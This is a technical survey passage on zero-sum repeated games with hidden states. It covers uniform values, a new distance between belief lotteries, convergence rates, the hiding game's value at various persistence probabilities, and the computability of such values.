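In Renault's earlier proof, an adversary chose when to stop averaging. Renault and Venel fix the length n of the average and let the adversary choose where it starts. As in the earlier proof, one can assume that the adversary first commits to a lottery over starting stages and that Player 1 knows this lottery. Player 1 then faces a single weighting, a mixture of n-stage windows, for which I(θ) is at most 2/n. If n is large enough, the value of the game with this weighting is within ε of v* for every lottery.

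Therefore, for any stage T, Player 1 has a single strategy whose average payoff is at least v* − ε over every window of n stages that starts by stage T. A compactness argument then gives one strategy that works for every starting stage.

A strategy of this kind works for every slowly changing weighting. If the game is divided into blocks of n stages, the weights within a block are almost equal, so Player 1 earns nearly v* times the block's total weight. Unequal weights reduce the payoff in a block by at most n times the sum of the weight changes within it, so the loss over the whole game is at most nI(θ). With n = 1,000 and I(θ) = 0.00001, this loss is at most 0.01.

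Player 2 uses the same separate blocks as in Renault's theorem. Player 2 then concedes at most S_n + nI(θ), where S_n is the supremum of v_{m,n} over m and is close to v* when n is large.

### A distance that does not grow

This argument requires the values to converge to v* for all weightings as I(θ) goes to 0. Renault and Venel derive this from a new distance between lotteries over beliefs. In the Wasserstein distance, two lotteries can be further apart than the signals that produce them. In the earlier example, which compared a perfect report with one that errs one time in five in state 1, the signals were 1/5 apart and the lotteries 1/3 apart.

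Renault and Venel's distance d* between two lotteries μ and ν is the smallest distance between any two joint laws of state and signal that lead to them. Passing from signals to beliefs therefore cannot increase the distance, and d* is the largest distance with this property. They prove that it is also the largest difference |f(μ) − f(ν)| over the continuous functions f on beliefs with

a f(p) − b f(q) ≤ ‖ap − bq‖ for all beliefs p, q and all numbers a, b ≥ 0.

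When a = b, this condition means that f is 1-Lipschitz. The cases where a ≠ b exclude some of the 1-Lipschitz functions used to define the Wasserstein distance. The remaining functions are, up to arbitrarily small errors, the non-revealing values of Aumann and Maschler's games with payoffs between −1 and 1. So d* measures how much the average non-revealing value of such a game can differ between two lotteries.

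To compare the two reports, let p be the probability of state 1, and let Player 2 choose between two columns, one with payoff 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the other with payoff −1 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2. The value is f(p) = min(p, 1/2 − 3p/2), which averages −1/2 under the perfect report and −3/10 under the other. The difference is 1/5, so d* is at least 1/5. It is exactly 1/5 because d* cannot exceed the distance between the joint laws, which is also 1/5.

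With d*, nearby positions in Player 1's one-player problem always lead to equally near ones, which Renault could not establish with the Wasserstein distance.

### A formula for the limit

Renault and Venel also characterise v* without any limit over n or λ. For a function w on beliefs and a lottery μ, let w(μ) be the average of w under μ. Call a pair (μ, y) invariant if, up to arbitrarily small errors, Player 1 can act so that the lottery over beliefs stays at μ and the stage pays y when Player 2 replies as well as possible. Then v* is the smallest continuous function w from beliefs to [0, 1] that meets two conditions:

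1. w(p) ≥ w(l(p, a)) for every belief p and every action a of Player 1;
2. w(μ) ≥ y for every invariant pair (μ, y).

To see why no such w can lie below v*, take an optimal path for a weighting θ and average its lotteries with weights θ. Moving every lottery one stage forward changes this average by at most a constant times I(θ). In the limit as I(θ) tends to 0, the average lottery and the average payoff form an invariant pair (μ, y), with y = v*(p). By condition 1, w never rises along the path, so w(p) ≥ w(μ) ≥ y. The function v* also meets both conditions.

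If the state is fixed and Player 1 has at least two actions, then l(p, a) can be any split of p into two points, so condition 1 holds exactly when w is concave. If a lottery μ stays the same from one stage to the next, Player 1 reveals nothing, because any revelation would raise the average of Σ_k (p^k)². Player 1 can then earn at most u(p) at belief p, and can earn u(p) by staying at any single belief p. Condition 2 therefore holds exactly when w ≥ u. The smallest function satisfying both conditions is Cav u, as Aumann and Maschler proved.

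In the two-state example with value 1/3, the long-run lottery over beliefs under the optimal strategy is invariant and gives a payoff of 1/3. No invariant pair gives a higher payoff, because averaging the score equation over an invariant lottery cancels the scores and leaves 1/3. The constant function 1/3 therefore meets both conditions, so v* = 1/3 at every belief.

### Weightings that need not be patient

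If I(θ) is small, every weight is small. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, also allows weightings that put much of the weight on the first few stages, as long as the weights never increase. He calls them impatient valuations and measures the distance between two of them by the largest difference between their weights at any stage.

Two valuations can be close in this sense even if they distribute the total weight very differently. The averages over one million and over two million stages are only 1/2,000,000 apart, but the second puts half its weight on stages where the first puts none. The general bound on the difference between their values is the sum over all stages of the absolute differences in weight. Here that sum is 1, so the bound is useless for payoffs in [0, 1].

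Neyman proves that if a zero-sum stochastic game with visible states has a uniform value, the value is uniformly continuous in the valuation. For every ε, each player can choose an ε-optimal strategy that varies uniformly continuously with the valuation, and each chosen strategy remains ε-optimal for all valuations within some fixed distance δ. Conversely, if both players can choose strategies in this way, the uniform value exists. The theorem allows infinitely many states. It also applies to every finite stochastic game with visible states, because Mertens and Neyman proved that these games have a uniform value.

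An exactly optimal strategy can change abruptly as the stage weights vary. Suppose a lone player chooses once whether to receive 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 point at every later stage. The first option is better if the first weight w_1 exceeds 1/2, and the second is better if w_1 is below 1/2. A player who accepts a near-optimal payoff can avoid this jump by choosing at random, with the probability of the first option rising linearly from 0 to 1 as w_1 goes from 0.45 to 0.55. This loses at most 0.0125.

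The proof of continuity has to deal with weight that moves off to infinity. For example, a valuation can put half of the weight on the first stage and spread the rest evenly over the first n stages. As n grows, these valuations approach a list with weight 1/2 on the first stage and 0 on every later stage, so half of the total is missing. Neyman assigns the missing weight, β, to the uniform value. Up to some cutoff stage, the player plays a finite game that ends with a payment of β times the uniform value of the state reached, and then switches to a strategy that is nearly optimal in every long game. One such strategy works for all valuations in a neighbourhood of a given limiting list. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover all the valuations, and the player mixes the corresponding strategies with probabilities that vary continuously with the valuation.

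The players can restart from the state at the cutoff only if they know it, so the proof fails for Player 2 when only Player 1 knows the state. Neyman states without proof that the games of Aumann and Maschler, where the state is fixed, still have robust strategies of this kind. If neither player sees the state and both have the same information, their common belief can serve as the state, and the theorem applies whenever the uniform value exists.

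The value is also uniformly continuous in the valuation when an informed controller moves the hidden state, a case Neyman does not discuss. In the auxiliary game, the recursive formula expresses the value as that of a finite game ending at the cutoff, with a final payoff equal to the remaining weight times the value of a patient game. By Renault and Venel's theorem, the patient game's value is uniformly close to v* over all beliefs. This argument does not provide strategies for Player 2, because Player 2 cannot compute the belief at the cutoff.

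### When patience lowers the value

None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. The best results on rates concern games in which the hidden state follows a Markov chain that neither player controls. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, derives them from a model of persuasion.

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model of persuasion, a sender who knows the state commits to a rule for sending signals. A receiver who knows the rule updates their belief and acts in their own interest. Suppose a judge convicts a defendant if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, and the initial probability is 1/4. If the prosecutor's evidence reveals the truth, the judge convicts with probability 1/4. If the evidence moves the judge's belief to 0 or 1/2 with equal odds, the judge convicts with probability 1/2. The most the sender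 can get is Cav u(p), where u(p) is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is p.

In Markovian persuasion, the state follows a Markov chain and the sender sends a signal at every stage. The sender's problem is almost the same as Player 1's in the auxiliary game, because payoffs depend on the other player's belief and each revelation affects later beliefs. The sender commits to a signalling rule in advance, so the receiver, unlike Player 2, knows the strategy being used.

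Shaiderman proves that if the chain starts from an invariant distribution π, one that the chain reproduces at every stage, then the discounted value v_λ(π) never rises as λ falls, so the sender does not gain from being more patient. The same holds for Player 1 in Renault's Markov chain games.

The proof makes Player 2 lose their memory at random. The discounted game can be treated as one that ends after each stage with probability λ, so its expected total payoff is v_λ(π)/λ. Suppose λ = 0.01 and, after each stage, there is also a probability of 0.02 that the game continues but Player 2 forgets everything seen so far. This does not hurt Player 1, because the beliefs Player 2 might have held at any stage average to π, so Player 1 can use the splitting lemma to recreate the same lottery over beliefs.

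Each stage is now followed, with probability 0.03, by an interruption, which either ends the game or erases memory. Every stretch between interruptions starts from π, so it is worth at most v_{0.03}(π)/0.03. Each interruption ends the game with probability 1/3, so there are three stretches on average, and the total is at most 3v_{0.03}(π)/0.03 = v_{0.03}(π)/0.01. The original total was v_{0.01}(π)/0.01, so v_{0.01}(π) ≤ v_{0.03}(π). The same argument works for any two values of λ. In Shaiderman's version, the sender plays a stochastic game against an adversary who can trigger the extra erasures.

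If the state is fixed, every distribution is invariant, and the theorem reduces to an earlier result by Sorin. If the starting distribution is not invariant, a more patient Player 1 can earn more. For example, if Player 2 initially knows the state in the hiding game, Player 1 earns 0 at the first stage, so v_1 = 0, but a patient Player 1 earns more if the state then changes occasionally. The n-stage values can also behave differently from the discounted ones. Lehrer and Yariv found games with a fixed secret and imperfect signals in which v_n is not monotone.

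### How large the error is

If the game's chain is ergodic, meaning that its distribution converges to the same limit from every starting state, the uniform value v* does not depend on the initial belief. Shaiderman proves that in this case the difference between the discounted value and v* shrinks faster than λ^α for every α < 1 as λ tends to 0. An error of order λ log(1/λ), for example, would meet this condition. When the state is fixed, the general bound on the error is only of order √λ.

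Because the values are concave, one can remove even the logarithm. Take a chain on two states that stays put with probability 3/4, so that π = (1/2, 1/2). If Player 1 ignores the state for one stage, Player 2's belief moves from p to the midpoint between p and π. This costs Player 1 at most λ. Since v_λ is concave,

v_λ(p) ≥ v_λ((p + π)/2) − λ ≥ (v_λ(p) + v_λ(π))/2 − λ,

and therefore v_λ(p) ≥ v_λ(π) − 2λ for every belief p.

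In a game of unknown length, Player 1 can play one λ-discounted game after another, ending each after every stage with probability λ. Whatever Player 2 believes when a new one starts, it earns at least v_λ(π) − 2λ per stage on average, so v* ≥ v_λ(π) − 2λ. By Shaiderman's monotonicity theorem v* ≤ v_λ(π), which gives

0 ≤ v_λ(π) − v* ≤ 2λ.

For λ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.002. With a fixed state and equal odds, the bound is √(λ/(2 − λ)), or about 0.022.

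The same reasoning works for every ergodic chain and every initial belief, with a constant in place of 2. After some number of silent stages, every possible belief contains a fixed share of one common distribution, which replaces π in the argument. No bound that holds in general can shrink faster than λ. For example, if each new state in the hiding game is equally likely to be either one, but Player 2 knows the first state, then v_λ = (1 − λ)/2 and v* = 1/2, so the gap is λ/2.

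This argument works only if Player 2's information goes out of date, and information about a fixed secret never does. Shaiderman leaves open whether similar rates hold when both players have changing secrets, as in Gensbittel and Renault's games.

If a player controls the state, convergence can be slower. In one of Renault and Venel's examples, a single player never learns the state, which starts at 0. Action b gives payoff 0 and moves the state from 0 to 1 with probability 1/2, and state 1 is permanent. Action a gives payoff 1 if the state is 1 and leaves the state unchanged. After n uses of b, the state is still 0 with probability 2^(−n), so the total loss is about λn + 2^(−n). The best n makes this of order λ log(1/λ), so the logarithm is necessary here.

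The general conditions in Renault and Venel's theorem allow even slower convergence. In the earlier example with points a, b and c, they replace the probability x² of reaching c with x^l, for any l > 1, and the error is then of order λ^((l−1)/l). With l = 1.1 and a payoff of 0 at c, v_λ is only about 0.72 when λ is one millionth, although the limit is 1.

### Payoffs on the whole infinite play

All these results concern weighted averages of stage payoffs. If the payoff depends on the infinite play in some other way, for instance on whether bad outcomes cluster too often, even a game with a fixed secret may have no value. In the counterexample of Castellon Koltun and colleagues, the players move in turn, and deleting any finite number of moves from the start doesn't change the payoff.

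## When can the value be calculated?

Renault proves that a game with an informed controller has a value and writes it as inf_n sup_m v_{m,n}, but there is no general rule for how large m and n must be to give a good approximation. Even one finite game can be too big to solve directly. If Player 1 has two actions, Player 2 may have seen any of 524,288 sequences of them before stage 20, and a strategy needs a mixed action for each. The recursive formula replaces these sequences with beliefs, but it requires computing a function on a continuum. Renault's example with value 1/3 is easy because only two beliefs occur under optimal play, but other transitions can lead to infinitely many.

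### The average-cost optimality equation

For some games one can skip the finite values and solve directly for the long run, as in the example with value 1/3. That calculation rested on the average-cost optimality equation,

v + V(p) = max_a [g(p, a) + V(l(p, a))] for every belief p,

where V is the bounded score, V(l(p, a)) is its average at the next belief, and g(p, a) is the stage payoff when Player 2 replies as well as possible.

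Each of the two inequalities that make up this equation gives a bound on its own. If the left side is at least as large as the bracket for every a and p, Player 1 cannot average more than v in the long run. If some rule for choosing a makes the bracket at least v + V(p) at every belief that can occur, Player 1 can guarantee v.

Finding V is the hard part. Hörner and colleagues show that if the value is the same from every starting belief and n(v_n(p) − v_n(p_0)) converges for some reference belief p_0, the limit solves the equation. One can therefore compute the values v_n of finite games, use them to guess the shape of V, and check the guess in the equation.

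### A state that persists with probability α

In another version of the hiding game, the state stays the same after each stage with probability α and switches otherwise, whatever the players do. Player 1 sees the state, and both players see the actions. It is enough to consider α ≥ 1/2, because renaming the states and actions at every second stage turns the game with α into the game with 1 − α.

Let p be the probability that Player 2 assigns to state 1. Hörner and colleagues show that Player 1 loses nothing by always playing so that L and R give the same expected payoff c. Player 1 then plays T with overall probability 1 − p and B with probability p. Player 2's probability of state 1 becomes c/(1 − p) after T and 1 − c/p after B, and the next step of the chain changes a probability q to 1 − α + (2α − 1)q. If Player 1 ignores the state, c = p(1 − p). The largest possible c is the smaller of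 p and 1 − p.

The greedy strategy takes this largest c at every stage. If p ≤ 1/2, Player 1 always plays T in state 1 and plays B in state 2 with probability p/(1 − p). B then proves that the state was 2, and the next belief is 1 − α. The equation for this strategy is

v + V(p) = p + (1 − p) V(1 − α + (2α − 1)p/(1 − p)) + p V(1 − α).

Beliefs always lie between 1 − α and α. If α ≤ 2/3, a T moves every belief p ≤ 1/2 in this range to at least 1/2. Now try V(p) = min(p, 1 − p)/(4α − 1). The right side becomes

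p + [(1 − p)α − (2α − 1)p + p(1 − α)]/(4α − 1) = (α + p)/(4α − 1),

which is V(p) plus α/(4α − 1). Beliefs above 1/2 are the mirror image. The greedy strategy therefore earns α/(4α − 1) against every strategy of Player 2.

Player 2 can hold Player 1 to the same number by remembering only Player 1's last action. After B, Player 2 plays L with probability 2α/(4α − 1) and R otherwise. After T, Player 2 swaps the two probabilities. The table gives Player 1's scores and the values of both actions against this rule, as in the example with value 1/3, but with every entry multiplied by 4α − 1.

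| Position | Score | Value of T | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1 after B** | 0 | α | α − 1 |
| **State 2 after B** | −1 | α − 1 | α − 1 |

The positions after T are the mirror image. In each row the larger value exceeds the score by α, so Player 1 cannot average more than α/(4α − 1). This bound is the value for α between 1/2 and 2/3. It equals 2/5 at α = 2/3 and 1/2 at α = 1/2, where it agrees with the earlier result for a state redrawn at random at every stage. Hörner and colleagues mention that Marino proved the same formula independently in 2005.

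### What breaks above 2/3

Player 2's rule still works for every larger α, so α/(4α − 1) remains an upper bound on the value. It is not always equal to the value, because at α = 1 it is 1/3 and the value is 1/4.

The difficulty is on Player 1's side. At α = 3/4, when Player 1 plays T at belief 1/4, the belief moves to 1/4 + (1/2)(1/3) = 5/12, which is still below 1/2. Player 2 can therefore no longer tell from the last observation alone which state is more likely, and needs a longer record of Player 1's actions to reply well.

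The greedy strategy's payoff is still easy to write down. At every belief, its expected payoff equals the probability of an action that discloses the state (at p ≤ 1/2, both are p). The long-run average is therefore the frequency of disclosures, or one divided by the average time between them:

1/(1 + u_0 + u_0u_1 + u_0u_1u_2 + …),

where u_n is the probability of no disclosure at the next stage, given that n stages have passed without one. At α = 2/3 the u_n alternate between 2/3 and 1/2, the sum is 5/2, and the average is 2/5 again.

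Hörner and colleagues solved one isolated case above α = 2/3 exactly. At α ≈ 0.7589, a root of 9α³ − 13α² + 6α − 1 = 0, the greedy strategy leads to only four beliefs and is optimal. Player 2 has an optimal rule with four memory settings, and the value is α/(1 − 3α + 6α²), about 0.3483. They asked whether the greedy strategy was also optimal at α = 3/4.

Bressaud and Quas proved that the greedy strategy is not always optimal. At α = 3/4, seven stages without a disclosure bring the belief to about 0.517 or 0.483, where the greedy strategy would reveal the state almost completely. If Player 1 instead accepts a 1% lower expected payoff at that belief, the next beliefs are slightly better for Player 1, and the long-run average rises from 0.35267910 to 0.35267964. They found a similar improvement of about 5 × 10^(−22) at α ≈ 0.73275.

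Bressaud and Quas also proved that the greedy strategy is optimal for every α up to 0.719. Player 2's matching strategy, described earlier, has no fixed bound on its memory, but the proof needs only a condition on the largest eigenvalue of a finite matrix to show that Player 1 cannot exploit it. A computer confirmed this condition at 10,000 random values of α between 0.719 and 0.732. They conjecture that the greedy strategy usually fails beyond about 0.732, with exceptions such as 0.7589.

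### The case α = 0.9

Renault named α = 0.9 as an open case in 2011, and no exact value seems to have been published since. The greedy strategy gives Player 1 about 0.248 by the formula above, which is less than the 1/4 from tossing a coin. The upper bound α/(4α − 1) is about 0.346.

The average-cost equation narrows this gap considerably. Try the score V(p) = −(25/8)(p − 1/2)² and write q for p(1 − p). For an expected payoff c, the bracket in the equation comes to

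c − 2(1/4 − q) − 2(c − q)²/q.

This is largest at c = 5q/4, where it equals 25q/8 − 1/2 = 9/32 + V(p). The value at α = 0.9 is therefore at most 9/32 = 0.28125. The same calculation gives the upper bound α/(8α − 4) for every α > 1/2. This bound is tighter than α/(4α − 1) when α > 3/4, and it tends to the correct value 1/4 as α tends to 1.

The maximising c also describes a strategy for Player 1, who plays T with probability 5(1 − p)/4 in state 1 and B with probability 5p/4 in state 2. Each T then raises Player 2's belief by exactly 0.1, and each B lowers it by the same amount. At belief 1/2, Player 1 chooses the action that suits the state with probability 5/8. Each action reveals little about the state, and the chain keeps pulling the belief back towards the middle.

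This strategy would earn 9/32 if Player 1 could always follow it, but when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2, one of the probabilities it requires exceeds 1. Suppose Player 1 plays greedily at those values of p. The bracket then falls short of 9/32 + V(p) by at most 0.022(p − 1/2)². The long-run average of (p − 1/2)² is at most 0.025, so the average loss is below 0.0006 per stage. The value at α = 0.9 therefore lies between 0.280 and 0.2813.

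The exact value thus remains open, but it can be approximated in every game where the state follows an ergodic chain that neither player controls. In these games, the discounted value differs from the uniform value by at most a constant times λ (see the section on rates), and one can compute discounted values to any accuracy by applying the recursive formula on a fine grid of beliefs.

### Very frequent play

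The formulas become simpler if the stages are very short. Suppose that n stages fit into one unit of time, that a stage's discount is about r/n, and that the state switches with probability about a/n from state 1 and b/n from state 2. As n grows, each stage has less weight in the total payoff and the state is less likely to switch between stages, but the discount rate and the switching rates per unit of time stay fixed.

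Pierre Cardaliaguet, Catherine Rainer, Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille studied this limit in *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013). Their theorem concerns discounted games in which neither player affects the chain, Player 1 sees the state and Player 2 sees only actions. The values converge to

v(p) = max E ∫ r e^(−rt) u(p_t) dt,

where u is the non-revealing value and the maximum is over all random belief processes p_t that Player 1 could produce. The beliefs must start from p on average. Between any two dates, they must move on average as the chain does, towards its invariant belief p* = b/(a + b).

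Only u appears because Player 1's extra gain from using the secret is of order 1/√n, as in Aumann and Maschler's game, so it vanishes in the limit.

The limit v is also the solution of a differential equation. With two states, let μ = r/(a + b), which is small when the players are patient compared with the speed of the chain. While Player 1 reveals nothing, the belief slides towards p*, and

v′(p)(p − p*) = μ(u(p) − v(p)).

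On any interval of beliefs where Player 1 reveals information, v is linear. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use this in an algorithm that starts at p*, where v equals Cav u(p*) for every discount rate, and works outwards to 0 and 1. At each point, the algorithm compares the slope v would have if Player 1 revealed nothing with the slope from the best way of holding the belief at some more distant point until it jumps back. Because v is concave, the algorithm extends v with the steeper slope when moving up from p* and the flatter one when moving down. The researchers prove that the intervals where Player 1 reveals nothing alternate with those where Player 1 reveals information, and that the algorithm ends after finitely many of them.

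### Silence and revelation in one example

One example is a version of Aumann and Maschler's mixed game in which state 1 turns into state 2 at rate 1 and state 2 is permanent. The non-revealing value is u(0) = −2/3, u = 0 between 1/3 and 2/3, and u(1) = 2/3. With r = 1, this gives p* = 0 and μ = 1.

Suppose Player 2 knows at the start that the state is 1. If Player 1 never reveals anything, the belief falls from 1 to 0 and the value is the integral of u from 0 to 1, which is 0 because the positive and negative parts cancel. If Player 1 always reveals the state, the discounted payoff is half of 2/3 plus half of −2/3, which is also 0. The optimal strategy gives Player 1 a higher payoff than either of these.

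1. For beliefs up to 1/3, Player 1 splits between 0 and 1/3. At 1/3 the payoff is 0, and Player 1 holds the belief there by disclosing state 2 at random times, at an overall rate of 1. After a disclosure the payoff is −2/3 for good. Half of the discounted weight falls before the disclosure, so v(1/3) = −1/3.
2. Just above 1/3, silence is better. Since u = 0 there, the differential equation reduces to (pv)′ = 0, and v(p) = −1/(9p).
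3. At some belief s, holding the belief at 1 and letting it jump down to s becomes better than silence. The straight line from s to 1 has slope (2/3 + 1/(9s))/(2 − s). Setting this equal to the slope 1/(9s²) of the silent part gives 3s² + s − 1 = 0, so s = (√13 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.434.

The value at belief 1 is therefore (1 − 2s)/(9s²), or about 0.077. (The paper's general formula for v gives this number, but the line that states v(1) separately has the wrong sign.)

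At first Player 1's actions keep confirming that the state is 1. Player 1 stops confirming when the state changes, and also at rate 0.77 while the state is still 1. When the confirmation stops, Player 2 cannot tell why and puts the probability of state 1 at 0.77/1.77 = 0.434. Player 1 then reveals nothing for 0.26 units of time, while this probability falls to 1/3, and after that begins to disclose state 2 at random times.

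The algorithm applies to two-state chains that the players cannot influence. It gives Player 1 a nearly optimal strategy if the stages are short enough, but it gives no strategy for Player 2. In the symmetric hiding game, the algorithm gives a value of 1/4 at belief 1/2 for every r. At α = 0.9 the uniform value is about 0.03 higher, which is what Player 1 gains from the longer stages.

### General algorithms and their limits

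Computer scientists study a wider class, zero-sum partially observable stochastic games, in which both players may lack information and both may affect the state. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) treats pursuit games in which only one side has an incomplete view. For the general class, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues replace the game with an equivalent one without hidden information and bound its value function above and below in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022). Their solver, a form of heuristic search value iteration, explores where the gap between the bounds is still large, and they prove that it reaches an ε-optimal solution in finite time.

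No such guarantee can hold for the uniform value across the whole class. Some of these games have no uniform value, as Ziliotto showed. Even where it always exists, it may be impossible to approximate. Chatterjee and colleagues credit Madani and others with proving this for blind decision problems, in which a single player chooses actions and learns nothing about the state. Approximating the value is undecidable for these problems, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary problem of this kind and a margin ε and always return a number within ε of the value.

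A program can still compute lower bounds that rise to the value. Chatterjee and colleagues report that in every finite decision problem with signals, for any ε > 0, some plan with finite memory comes within ε of the limit value, so the program can run through all such plans and keep the best result so far. Because the problem is undecidable, no program can also produce upper bounds that always fall to the value, so there is no general way to tell when a lower bound is close enough to stop. Under the Doeblin condition described earlier, a program can approximate the value with a known error.

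No algorithm can approximate the uniform value in every game that satisfies the assumptions of Gensbittel and colleagues on a more informed controller, because these games include blind decision problems, for which no such algorithm exists. This argument does not apply to Renault's games, where the controller always knows the state. In those games, the value can be approximated when the state follows an ergodic chain that neither player controls. These results do not show whether one algorithm works for all of Renault's other games.
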